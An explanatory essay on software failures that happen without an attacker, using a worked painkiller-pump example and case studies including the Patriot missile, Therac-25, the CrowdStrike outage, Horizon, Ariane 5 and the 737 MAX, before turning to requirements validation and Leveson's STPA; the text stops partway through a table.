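# Software failures without an attacker: their causes, how software is assured, and what security history implies for generative AI

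## What is a software failure, and how does it differ from an attack?

A software failure happens when a program's outward behaviour differs from what it should do, as when a payroll system pays someone twice or a booking site stops responding. Many failures happen without an attack. Software assurance is the work of giving people justified confidence that a system will behave acceptably, by testing it, proving things about it, or building it so that one mistake does little harm. Computer security, a neighbouring field, deals with people who want the system to misbehave. The two fields developed largely separately and have different vocabularies, but they often deal with the same coding mistakes.

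### Fault, error, failure

In everyday speech, a "bug" can mean a mistake in the code, the wrong number it produces, or the crash that follows. Engineers distinguish between these, usually with the definitions in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A failure occurs when the service that users receive departs from correct service. An error is a wrong state inside the system that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of the error, and in software it is usually a defect in the code, the design or the requirements.

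In an invented example of this chain, a hospital pump is meant to give a patient a dose of painkiller at the press of a button, but never within 30 minutes of the previous dose. Its program stores the time of the last dose as minutes after midnight, so 14:00 is 840 and 23:50 is 1,430. At each press, it subtracts the stored time from the current time, drops any minus sign, and gives a dose if the result is 30 or more.

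The fault is that the subtraction ignores the date. Whenever midnight falls between the dose and the press, the result is 1,440 − *g* minutes instead of the true gap of *g* minutes.

| Last dose | Button press | True gap | Gap the program computes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | 14:15 | 15 min | 15 min | Refusal, correct |
| 23:50 | 00:40 | 50 min | 1,390 min | Dose, correct |
| 23:50 | 00:05 | 15 min | 1,425 min | Dose, 15 minutes too early |

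At 14:15 the fault is latent (Avižienis and colleagues say "dormant"): the code contains it, but this press does not trigger it. The press at 00:40 does trigger it, and the pump's memory now holds an error, 1,390 minutes instead of 50. This does no harm, because both numbers are above 30 and the patient was due a dose anyway. At 00:05 the same kind of error leads to a failure, because it changes what the pump does and the patient gets a dose too soon. The fault can also make the pump wrongly refuse a dose, which does less damage. This happens to a patient whose last dose was 23 hours and 40 minutes ago, because the program calculates the gap as 20 minutes.

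Many errors, like the one at 00:40, never cause a failure. Avižienis and colleagues point out that a later step may overwrite a wrong value, the system may never need it, or redundancy in the design, sometimes unplanned, may compensate for it. This spares the patients, but it also means that engineers can't take a record without failures as proof that a program works correctly, since it could be producing wrong values every night.

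The chain can also continue from one component to the next. If the pump reports its doses to a computer at the nurses' station, the pump's failure is an external fault for that computer and can cause further errors there.

### Why unchanging code fails at unpredictable times

Fan blades crack and capacitors bulge, but the pump's program doesn't wear out. It does the same subtraction on the thousandth night as on the first. *Software Never Fails*, a post on the blog Entropic Thoughts, concludes from this that software cannot fail at all, because a failure is the event in which a part goes from working to broken, whereas a design error was there from the start.

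This is mostly a dispute about the word "failure". If a failure is a departure from correct service, then the pump's service was correct at 23:50 and incorrect at 00:05, whatever we call the state of its code. But the underlying point is a good one, and it affects when a spare is useful. A spare power supply helps because two supplies seldom break at the same moment, whereas a spare pump running the same program would make the same mistake at the same minute. Avižienis and colleagues likewise hold that identical copies don't protect against design faults that show up reliably under the same conditions, and that protecting against those faults requires copies with separate designs.

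Programs that run for a long time can appear to wear out, which is called software aging. A program may keep claiming memory without releasing it, or accumulate small rounding errors, until it slows down or stops. The code has not changed, though, and a restart usually clears the accumulated errors.

So where does the apparent randomness come from? Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, puts it in the inputs. If a program fails on a particular input, it will fail on that input every time until somebody removes the fault. What nobody knows is when an input of that kind will next arrive. No one on the ward can say on which night a patient will take a dose at ten to twelve and press again a quarter of an hour later. (If doses fall evenly round the clock and an impatient second press comes at a random moment in the following half hour, about one such press in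 a hundred straddles midnight.)

"Input" has a broad meaning here, because a failure may also depend on what the program did earlier or on what other programs on the same computer are doing. According to Avižienis and colleagues, most of the faults that remain in large, complex software depend on such conditions, and engineers can find it very hard to trigger them again.

Faults also differ enormously in how often they cause failures. Littlewood reproduces figures that Adams published in 1984 from problem reports on large IBM systems. About a third of the faults were so obscure that each would cause a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of running. At most about one per cent were in the most troublesome class, where each fault would cause a failure about every 19 months on average. If 5,000 machines ran the software, however, each of the obscure faults would cause a failure on one of them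 about once a year.

Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, define a program's operational profile as a list of its inputs with their relative frequencies in real use, and treat the input at any given moment as a random draw from that list. The pump's fault never produces a failure on a day-surgery ward, where the patients go home at six, but the same pump running the same code is dangerous on a ward with overnight patients. For this reason Littlewood insists that reliability is a property of a program in a particular environment. The same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another.

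A small change in how software is used can be enough to cause failures, because the inputs that trigger a fault tend to lie close together. In the pump, these inputs are doses late in the evening followed by presses soon after midnight. *The Variation of Software Survival Time for Different Operational Input Profiles* (Bishop, 1993) examined 30 faults in two experimental programs for shutting down a nuclear reactor and mapped the inputs on which each one caused a failure. For every fault, these inputs formed connected regions rather than isolated points. The programs were fairly simple, and many of the faults were large ones found during development, so the result may not hold for all the faults that remain in finished software. Still, if a program's ordinary inputs lie close to such a region, a slight change in use can move many more of them into it.

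Bishop also analyzed inputs that move in small steps, as temperatures and pressures do. When these inputs change faster, the program crosses the bad regions more often, and the time between failures gets shorter even though the overall share of failing runs stays the same. This could mean that software is more likely to fail, in Bishop's words, "just when you need it".

### What the software should do

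All of this assumes that somebody knows what the pump should do. A requirement states what a system must achieve in the world around it. A specification states how the system must behave to meet the requirement, and the implementation is the program and hardware that produce the system's actual behavior.

The difference between a requirement and a specification becomes clear when one tries to write the specification. *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) gives the example of a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. The requirement is that nobody enters without paying, but the computer that controls the turnstile cannot detect when someone enters. It can detect a coin in the slot and a push on the barrier, and it can lock and unlock the barrier. The developers therefore have to turn the requirement into a specification, which is a rule about coins, pushes and locks.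 To do so, they rely on facts about the turnstile that hold whatever the computer does: a visitor cannot push a locked barrier, a visitor has to push before entering, and the next visitor cannot push until the last one is through. If one of those facts turns out to be false, the computer may follow the rule and still not meet the requirement.

The pump has the same gap. The requirement is that the patient never has a dangerous amount of painkiller in the blood, but the pump cannot measure that amount, so its specification covers button presses and minutes. Linking the two requires the assumption that the patient gets the drug from nowhere else. Suppose a nurse injects the drug by hand at 14:00. Even if the pump's subtraction is correct, it may add a dose at 14:05, and the patient may come to harm while the program meets its specification.

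Avižienis and colleagues count that as a failure too, one that exposes a fault in the specification. They accept that, as a result, people may recognise such a failure only after the damage, and may disagree about whether it was a failure.

Checking a system includes both verification and validation. Verification checks that the software meets its specification, and it has a fair chance of catching the midnight subtraction. Validation checks that the requirements and the specification are the right ones, so the problem of the nurse with the syringe would have to be caught there. Barry Boehm's 1984 mnemonic, which GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* repeats, is "am I building the product right?" for verification and "am I building the right product?" for validation. Engineers can automate much of verification if the specification is precise. Validation is harder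 to automate because engineers can't learn from the pump's code or specification that wards have nurses with syringes.

### When somebody wants the failure

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, write as engineers of critical systems such as aircraft flight control. They use "safety" for harm that a system does to its surroundings and "security" for harm that the surroundings do to the system. If the pump gives an early dose by mistake, that is a safety problem. If a stranger tampers with its settings over the hospital network, that is a security problem, which may well soon become a safety problem too. They warn that people who work on AI use "safety" for harms of nearly every kind, so the word can mean different things in two documents about the same system.

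An attack also fits into the chain of fault, error and failure, as Avižienis and colleagues define it as a malicious fault from outside the system. To succeed, it usually needs a vulnerability, which is a fault already inside the system that lets the outside one do harm. The typical vulnerability is an honest mistake, such as forgetting to check that an incoming message fits the memory reserved for it. Sometimes developers deliberately leave out a protection to save money or keep the product easy to use. Either way, the attacker normally exploits a weakness that someone else introduced without meaning any harm.

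The pump's midnight fault therefore belongs to both fields. A patient in pain triggers it by accident, on a night when the times happen to line up. Someone who wants more of the drug than the doctor ordered, and who has noticed the fault, can make the times line up every night. The same subtraction releases the same early dose in both cases, but the attacker, rather than the ward's ordinary routine, now determines the inputs, so there is little reassurance in knowing how rarely they occur by chance.

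### Generative models

This vocabulary is harder to apply to generative models. A generative model is a program that produces text, images, sound or computer code, and nobody writes out its behaviour line by line. Instead, an automatic procedure called training adjusts a huge set of numbers until the model predicts a huge collection of examples well. A language model learns to assign a probability to every possible next fragment of a text. To produce an answer, the software usually draws one fragment at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process, so the same question can produce different answers. No document specifies the right output for every possible request, and it is hard to imagine what one would contain for a request such as a letter of condolence. Bloomfield and Rushby see difficulties at both ends of the traditional process. Engineers do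 not know in enough detail how a learned system works in any particular instance, so its workings are hard to specify and verify. And because developers offer general-purpose models as components for many applications, much of the work on requirements has to wait until someone builds a particular application and knows where it will run.

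## How does a mistake in the code cause harm?

Investigators can often trace a failure in conventional software, unlike one in a learned model, to particular lines of code. They did so after a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud missile in 1991, after a radiation machine gave two cancer patients fatal overdoses in 1986, and after a security update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024. The UK Post Office's accounting system, Horizon, instead kept running and produced wrong figures, and people went to prison because of them.

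### Rounding: the Patriot battery at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. It killed 28 soldiers and wounded 97 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. A Patriot missile battery was there to shoot down Scuds, but it never fired. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, examined the battery's code. Its report, *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), traces the failure to the way the computer converted time.

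When a Patriot's radar detects something that may be a Scud, the computer predicts where the object will appear next, and the radar searches only that area, called the range gate. If the object appears there, the computer treats it as a Scud and the battery can fire. The prediction depends on the object's speed and the time since the last detection, so an error in that time puts the range gate in the wrong place.

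The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second, and the program multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, which computers use, 0.1 is the endless fraction 0.000110011001100…, just as one third is 0.333… in decimal. The computer's registers, the slots in which it does arithmetic, held only 24 binary digits. In *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, Skeel worked out from the size of the errors that the program kept 23 digits after the point and dropped the rest. This made the stored value of 0.1 too small by one part in 2²⁰, or about one in a million.

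- Error per tick: 0.1 × 2⁻²⁰ ≈ 0.0000000954 seconds
- Ticks in 100 hours: 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000
- Error after 100 hours: 3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds

A Scud flying at 3,750 miles an hour, the speed that GAO gives, covers about 575 metres in that time. (GAO's own table has 687 metres, which would fit a missile doing 2,000 metres a second.)

There is a puzzle here, which Skeel noticed. To predict where a missile will be, the program needs only the time between two detections. If the clock is a third of a second slow at both, the error should cancel when the program subtracts one time from the other. Skeel's inquiries turned up the missing piece. When the Army adapted the software to fast missiles, programmers added a more accurate routine for converting the time. The program needed it in about half a dozen places, but they did not insert it in all of them. Take two detections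 one second apart, after 100 hours of running:

| Conversion used | Earlier time (s) | Later time (s) | Computed gap (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old routine for both | 359,999.6567 | 360,000.6567 | 1.0000 |
| New routine for both | 360,000.0000 | 360,001.0000 | 1.0000 |
| Old, then new | 359,999.6567 | 360,001.0000 | 1.3433 |

So an incomplete improvement made the rounding dangerous. Skeel doesn't name a source, and GAO doesn't mention the mixture of routines, but the calculations don't account for the miss without something like it.

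The designers had expected Patriots to face aircraft and cruise missiles in Europe, and to stay in one place for only a few hours. In the Gulf, the batteries ran in one place for days. On 11 February the Army received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. The shift grows in proportion to running time, so after about 20 hours it would reach 50 per cent, the point at which the system loses the target. According to GAO, Army officials never did this calculation. They assumed that other users did not run their systems for eight hours at a stretch. They did correct the software, and on 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was.

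By the 25th, the battery at Dhahran had been on for more than 100 hours. Restarting it, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock to zero. The corrected software arrived the next day. The rounding error kept the battery from trying to intercept the Scud, but a correct clock might not have saved the 28 soldiers, since Skeel mentions serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

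### Timing: the Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave massive overdoses to six patients. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened from lawsuits and regulators' files.

The machine could treat shallow tumours with a beam of electrons, or deeper ones with X-rays, which it made by firing the electrons at a target. X-ray treatment needed a beam about 100 times stronger because a filter in its path absorbed most of the energy. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode. The main danger was that the machine would fire the stronger beam without the filter in place.

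This seems to be what happened in Tyler, Texas, on 21 March 1986. The operator typed "x" for X-ray, noticed that the prescription was for electrons, and corrected it to "e". Several parts of the program were running at once and sharing the same stored values:

1. The set-up task read "x", looked up the beam settings for X-rays and began to set the machine's magnets, which took about eight seconds.
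2. Within those eight seconds, the operator moved the cursor up, changed "x" to "e" and returned to the bottom of the screen.
3. A separate task read the new "e" and moved the turntable to the electron position.
4. The set-up task was meant to watch for edits and start again if it found one. But it checked only while a certain marker was on, and its own waiting routine switched the marker off the first time it ran. It missed the edit and kept the X-ray settings.

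The screen showed "e" and "beam ready", and apparently no part of the program compared the turntable with the beam settings. Programmers call this a race condition: the result depends on which of two activities gets there first. If the operator had taken ten seconds over the correction, the treatment would have gone normally. (Leveson and Turner take these details from AECL's own description and warn that it leaves some questions open.)

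The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". It showed 6 units of radiation delivered out of 202, probably because the beam had overloaded the instruments that measured it. The operator pressed the key for "proceed", and the machine fired again. The patient had been prescribed 180 rads. Later simulations suggest that he received between 16,500 and 25,000. He died five months after the accident. Three weeks after this first accident, the same operator made the same quick correction for another patient, who died within a month.

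After the first Tyler accident, AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day and could not produce a Malfunction 54. After the second, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator to reproduce it and found that it required fast typing, which took some practice. When AECL tried again, its engineer could not reproduce the malfunction until Hager explained that he had to type fast. The Tyler machine had treated more than 500 patients in the two years before the first accident there, and the operator had been getting faster at typing.

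An older model, the Therac-20, contained the same fault. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, noticed that its fuses blew whenever a new class of students started using it. The students made many odd corrections at the console, and some of these triggered the fault. But the Therac-20 had protective circuits and mechanical interlocks, independent of the computer, that kept the beam from turning on. AECL decided not to duplicate all of these on the Therac-25 and relied more on software. The comparison is close to a natural experiment, because the same coding mistake that blew fuses on the Therac-20 led to a fatal dose on the Therac-25. AECL's 1983 safety analysis of the Therac-25 left out programming errors, yet it gave a probability of 10⁻¹¹ that the computer would select the wrong energy, without justifying the number.

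Nobody stopped after the first warnings, which operators had little reason to treat as dangerous. An operator involved in one of the overdoses testified that malfunction messages were common and mostly had nothing to do with patients' safety. At another clinic, a therapist reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. The manual did not explain the codes, and the trainers had spoken of "so many safety mechanisms" that an overdose seemed virtually impossible.

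AECL had less excuse. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, it blamed a switch, although it couldn't reproduce the problem. It then told customers in a letter that its modifications had made the machine safer by "at least five orders of magnitude". Staff at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, later wrote that this letter was one reason they did not suspect the machine when a patient developed striped burns. AECL told Yakima that an overdose was impossible and that there had apparently been no similar injuries. It told the hospital in Tyler much the same after the first accident there.

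In 1987 AECL announced a hardware circuit that cuts the beam after a single pulse if the radiation is too strong, whatever the software is doing. Leveson and Turner argue that this kind of protection matters more than any individual correction, since "there will always be another bug". The machine's history supports this, as another patient at Yakima received an overdose in January 1987 after AECL had made several repairs.

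### Unchecked input: the CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike sells security software that monitors customers' computers for attacks. On 19 July 2024, one of its updates crashed 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1 per cent of the total, according to Microsoft figures in GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices*. The update was a file of patterns, with no program code, for the installed program to compare with activity on the computer. Such files let CrowdStrike keep up with new methods of attack without changing the program each time.

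CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the problem to February of that year, when the company added a new type of pattern. Its definition listed 21 fields, but the program supplied values for only 20. This made no difference for five months because every pattern had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the program never needed to look at the value. In the July update, one pattern had a specific criterion in that field instead.

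The program stored its values as a list of 20 memory addresses, each pointing to a piece of text. To check the new pattern, it looked for a 21st entry, which didn't exist, so it took the next number in memory and treated that as an address. It checked that the number wasn't zero, then tried to read from the address, which led to no valid memory. Reading past the end of the list is an out-of-bounds read, one of a large family of memory errors in which a program reads or writes outside the space set aside for its data. Comparing the entry number with the length of the list would have prevented the error, and CrowdStrike added that comparison six days later.

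CrowdStrike checked the file before sending it, but the checking tool compared the patterns with the definition, which specified 21 fields, so the file passed. The company had also run 12 automated test cases on the new type of pattern, all with a wildcard in the 21st field, and a stress test designed to match any value. Nobody had run the new patterns through the part of the program that interprets them.

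When an ordinary application reads memory it shouldn't, the operating system closes it and the user starts it again. But CrowdStrike's program ran partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) confirms the out-of-bounds read from crash reports and explains that kernel code cannot fail and restart like a normal application, so Windows has to stop the whole machine.

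Security software is still put in the kernel because it can monitor every program from there, and attackers find it harder to switch off, even with administrator's rights. It can also load early, before most malicious software can run. On 19 July the early loading made recovery harder. Machines went into what TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* calls reboot loops, and the repair was to start each one in safe mode, a reduced version of Windows, and delete the file. CrowdStrike has since begun releasing such files in stages, so that a bad one should reach fewer machines.

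### Silent wrong data: Horizon

The Post Office, which the British government owns, began installing Horizon, a system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches in 1999. According to NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News*, faults in the software produced apparent shortfalls, and the Post Office held the subpostmasters who ran the branches personally liable for the shortfalls.

A small mistake in the code can be enough to cause harm. For example, if a branch receives £2,000 in cash and the system records it twice, the accounts will show £2,000 more than the safe contains. The screen doesn't freeze and no error message appears, so to anyone who trusts the accounts, it looks as if somebody has taken £2,000.

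A shortfall of this kind means either that the money has gone or that the figure is wrong. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not. An earlier rule had required prosecutors to show that a computer was working properly before they could use its records, but Parliament repealed it in 1999, the year Horizon arrived. In practice, a subpostmaster had to cast doubt on a system that someone else had built and ran, usually without access to its technical records.

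The presumption makes some sense for a machine that is either working or visibly broken, but software can be right almost everywhere and wrong in one branch on one afternoon. Suppose that 10,000 branches balance their accounts every week and the system gets 99.99 per cent of the balances right. It still produces 52 false shortfalls a year. If thieves cause another 50, then software errors account for about half of all the shortfalls that prosecutors see. A court needs to know how often a reported shortfall is false, and the system's general reliability doesn't settle that.

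The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, led by Sir Wyn Williams, published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. Its *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) calls the ordeal "disastrous". Some people were held responsible for small sums, while others went to prison for crimes they had not committed. The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* puts the number of wrongful convictions between 1999 and 2015 at about 1,000. It also reports that the inquiry found a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves because of what happened to them.

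The same article reports a finding that Post Office bosses should have known the system was faulty but kept maintaining that it was accurate. Hyde (2026), in *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal*, goes further and writes of computer evidence "known to be flawed". Whether they knew or only should have known matters a good deal for the individuals concerned, but Volume 1 doesn't resolve this because it covers the human cost and compensation. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* gave September 2026 as the earliest possible date for the rest of the report, which had apparently not come out by 1 December, when NewsNow carried reports that the police were focusing on 15 suspects.

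In a statement on the first volume, the Post Office's chair, Nigel Railton, said that "lots of people made choices over two decades" and that the organisation had not listened to postmasters. His account seems right. An accountant can correct a wrong ledger total the same day, and such errors led to prison sentences only through the decisions of managers, prosecutors and courts.

### The four cases compared

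| Case | What triggered the fault | Why tests missed it | What turned the wrong state into harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | Running for more than about 20 hours | The Army did not expect such long runs, and tested endurance only afterwards | The radar looked in the wrong place, and nobody had told the crew when to restart |
| Therac-25 | A correction typed within about eight seconds | Testers typed more slowly than an experienced operator | No independent hardware blocked the beam |
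| CrowdStrike | The first specific criterion in the 21st field | Every test had a wildcard in that field | The program ran in the kernel, so one bad read stopped the machine |
| Horizon | Transactions at particular branches | The inquiry has yet to report on this; in use, a false shortfall looked like a real one | The Post Office and the courts trusted the figure over the person |

The triggers were all ordinary things that users could be expected to do sooner or later, such as leaving a machine switched on, typing quickly or filling in a field. In the first three cases the testers had kept one condition fixed, probably without thinking of it as an input. The Patriot program's answer, for example, depended on the system's running time as well as the radar echo, but running time is less obviously an input.

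The cases differ in how much warning came before the harm. CrowdStrike's fault gave no warning in five months of use, so only a better check could have caught it. The Army had the Israeli data two weeks before the Scud hit, AECL had heard from Hamilton and Yakima before Tyler, and subpostmasters disputed Horizon's figures for years. In those three cases, somebody had already seen the system go wrong, but the people who could have acted had a reason to dismiss the report as a misunderstanding, an isolated case or a lie.

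## Why do systems fail when the software does what was specified?

CrowdStrike's engineers could fix their program by adding one missing comparison. Other accidents are harder to blame on a line of code, because the program met its specification and the specification was wrong about the vehicle, the sensors or the people in charge.

### Ariane 5: code that was safe on another rocket

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course about 37 seconds after its ignition sequence began, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures which way the rocket is pointing and how it is moving.

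The unit came almost unchanged from Ariane 4, where it worked well. Before launch, its software's alignment function worked out which way was down and which way was north. Its results were meaningless after lift-off, but Ariane 4's engineers kept it running for a while so that if the countdown stopped in the last few seconds, they could resume without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the feature, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software. The alignment function therefore ran for about the first 40 seconds of flight.

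During that time, the function calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit whole number, which can't go above 32,767. The engineers had looked for operations that might overflow and found seven variables at risk. They protected four but left the other three, including this one, unprotected to keep the computer's workload below 80 per cent. They had reasoned that these three either had a physical limit or would stay far below the maximum. This one did stay below the maximum on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 builds up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the number became too large about ten seconds before the function was due to switch off.

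1. The backup unit, which had the same hardware and software and was doing the same calculation, overflowed first and shut down.
2. About 0.05 seconds later, the active unit did the same.
3. The active unit sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer read as flight data. To correct a deviation that had not happened, the computer swivelled the engine nozzles as far as they would go.
4. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel. The airflow broke it apart, which set off the self-destruct system, as intended.

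The specification called for the shutdown, and the Board writes that the supplier "was only following the specification given to it". If the unit's software couldn't complete an operation, it was to report a failure, save a record and stop the processor. This makes sense when a chip has died, because the other unit can take over, and according to the Board the Ariane programme was used to considering only random hardware failures. On flight 501 the hardware in both units was working, and the rule shut them both down.

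Engineers call this a common mode failure, in which one cause disables both the main unit and its backup. Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, in *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure*, surveyed research, standards and past civil aircraft programmes and found that people recognise the problem but have no preferred way of protecting against it. A separately designed backup might have saved Ariane 5 if its programmers had happened to choose a larger format for that number. But they would have worked from the same specification, and the project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of it.

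That omission also explains why nobody tested the unit with the accelerations of an Ariane 5 flight, although the supplier tested it rigorously for its physical environment, even beyond what Ariane 5 required. The project had planned to include the real units in its simulations of complete flights. In 1992 it replaced them with software models, partly because the test equipment could not generate signals precise enough for checking navigation. The Board accepts that the reasons were technically valid but thinks the project should have accepted a less accurate simulation, since a test with the real software could have revealed the overflow.

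The Flight 501 failure can't be blamed on the specification alone, because a programmer could have protected the conversion, and the Board itself blames "specification and design errors". The Board's recommendations deal mostly with assumptions, though. It wanted engineers to check all the flight software for unstated assumptions about the values the equipment would supply, to include trajectory data in specifications and tests, and to run only the functions needed in flight. It also wanted them to presume that software is faulty until the best available methods show that it is correct.

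### The 737 MAX: one sensor and an idealised pilot

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward. In some steep manoeuvres this made the nose rise more readily, so Boeing added a program called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to push it down. MCAS tilted the horizontal part of the tail if the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was too high. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight.

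In October 2018, on Lion Air flight 610 from Jakarta, that sensor gave a reading about 20 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, the pilots brought it back up, and a few seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. This repeated until the aircraft hit the sea. In March 2019, a false reading led to a similar struggle on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. The two crashes killed 346 people. In both, MCAS responded to a high angle-of-attack reading as Boeing had designed it to, but the reading was wrong.

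Boeing's engineers wrongly assumed that a single bad sensor would not lead to a catastrophe, because the pilots would step in. They also wrongly assumed that the pilots would recognise the tail's movement within seconds and respond with an existing emergency procedure. US accident investigators found that Boeing's simulator tests of this reproduced the tail's movement but not the other effects of a bad sensor. On the real flights, the control column was shaking to warn of a stall, and the instruments on the two sides showed different speeds and heights. Boeing had also not described MCAS in the pilots' manual. The revised MCAS compares both sensors and pushes the nose down only once for each high reading.

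Bloomfield and Rushby call the crashes a "typical (but egregious)" example of a failure in requirements validation, because nobody had dealt with the likelihood and hazards of a fault in one sensor. Verification would not have helped much, since the code could have met its specification and still caused both crashes.

### What Lutz found on Voyager and Galileo

Two disasters don't show how common such failures are. In *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical Embedded Systems*, Lutz (1993) examined a larger sample of 387 software errors that engineers had found while putting together and testing the systems of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. Lutz classed 87 of the Voyager errors and 122 of the Galileo errors as safety-related because they could have had significant or catastrophic effects. For each error, Lutz asked what was wrong in the program, what human mistake had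 led to it, and what weakness in the way people worked had made that mistake likely.

The most common type of safety-related error was a function that existed but behaved wrongly, which accounted for 52 per cent of these errors on Voyager and 47 per cent on Galileo. In other cases an operation was missing, often a check that incoming data were reasonable, or two components were incompatible. Another type of error, a wrong value in a condition or limit, had a 73 per cent chance of being safety-related.

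Most of the mismatches between components resulted from poor communication between teams, typically the programmers and the systems engineers, and seldom from problems within a team. The other types of error occurred mainly because people had not recognised or understood a requirement. In nearly half of those cases, the requirement was missing. Errors that were not safety-related more often came from the design phase.

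NASA (2013) reported a similar finding from a later review of spacecraft software. Most of the 130 root causes involved a poor understanding of a function or an interface, rather than coding errors. This may be partly because software is usually the only thing engineers can still change late in a project. They use it to work around hardware problems, so its requirements keep growing after the time for careful analysis has passed.

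Lutz's percentages cover errors that engineers caught before launch, which may differ from the ones that survive testing and cause accidents. The percentages also depend on how far back one traces each error. A function that behaves wrongly departs from its functional requirements, which by the usual definition is a matter for verification. Lutz attributes many of these errors to requirements because the programmer had misunderstood what the function was for. Both descriptions are accurate, but someone who stopped at Lutz's first question would count far more coding errors than someone who went on to the second.

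### Do aircraft accidents ever come from bad verification?

Bloomfield and Rushby make a much stronger claim about aviation, that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify that the software and its specification met the safety requirements. They write that all have been attributed to failures in requirements validation, some of which were traced further back to a wrong picture of the environment, a poor hazard analysis or the organisation behind them. They find this striking because the industry verifies software with fairly elementary methods, mainly code reviews, automatic code checks and testing, and uses very little mathematical proof.

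If they are right, a manufacturer with money to spare should probably spend it on requirements. But they don't list or count the accidents, and there can't be many, because modern airliners rarely crash. If there have been ten relevant accidents, and bad verification causes one in ten on average, the chance that it caused none of them is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. So finding none among ten would be some evidence for the claim, but it couldn't rule out that bad verification causes a modest share of accidents.

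Investigators also have some freedom in choosing the cause. If a program does something dangerous that its specification didn't forbid, they can always say that a requirement was missing. Leveson, the co-author of the Therac-25 investigation, reviewed spacecraft losses and found that several official reports blamed the software but never examined how it was developed. *Fatal Software Failures in Spaceflight*, which covers more than two dozen mishaps, warns that it can be hard to attribute an accident to software with certainty.

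A recall in November 2025 complicates the claim. Airbus told airlines to change the flight-control software on about 6,000 A320-family aircraft, after one of them had suddenly pitched down in flight the month before. Airbus said that intense solar radiation could corrupt data that the flight controls depended on. The remedy for most of the aircraft was to go back to an earlier version of the software, so an update had apparently made them more vulnerable and still passed its checks. Whether this counts as bad verification depends on what the requirements specified about corrupted data, which Airbus's explanation doesn't cover. The incident doesn't refute Bloomfield and Rushby, because it did not cause a crash, but a count of crashes would miss it.

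The claim probably doesn't carry over to ordinary software. Aviation's slow, expensive verification methods remove most coding mistakes before an aircraft flies, so it is natural that the remaining accidents have other causes. CrowdStrike's missing comparison is the kind of mistake those methods are good at catching. *Engineering Safety-Related Requirements for Software-Intensive Systems* quotes a 1995 analysis by the Health and Safety Executive, the British workplace regulator, of 34 control-system incidents outside aviation. An inadequate specification was the primary cause in 15 of them (44 per cent), a large share but less than half.

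### Leveson's alternative: accidents as failures of control

Even so, a good deal of the harm starts before anyone writes code, and engineers need a way to look for it there. Hazard analysis is the search for combinations of circumstances that could lead to harm. Traditional methods start with parts that break. An analyst might ask what happens if a valve sticks, or work backwards from an explosion to the component failures that could produce it. On Ariane 5, an analyst using these methods would have concluded that the backup unit was enough protection.

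*The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* (2004), a review by Leveson, reports that in almost all aerospace accidents involving software, the software behaved as its designers intended, but that behaviour was unsafe for the system as a whole. Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which may be a program, a pilot or a manager, issues commands based on a model of the thing it controls, and gets feedback that should keep the model up to date. When the model is wrong, a command can be dangerous even though nothing has broken. MCAS acted on a false angle-of-attack reading, and the Lion Air crew were fighting a program that their manual hadn't described.

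Leveson's hazard analysis method, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), is based on this idea. The painkiller pump, which must leave at least 30 minutes between doses, is simple enough to show how the method works.

The analysts first name the loss they want to prevent, which is harm to the patient, and the hazard that could lead to it, which is too much painkiller in the blood. Next they draw the control loop. The doctor sets the dose, the nurse programs the pump, and the pump gives the drug to the patient. The pump gets feedback from only two places, the button and its own clock. The analysts then take each command in turn and ask about four ways in which it could be unsafe. For "give a dose", the answers might be these:

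| Way in which the command could be unsafe | Example |
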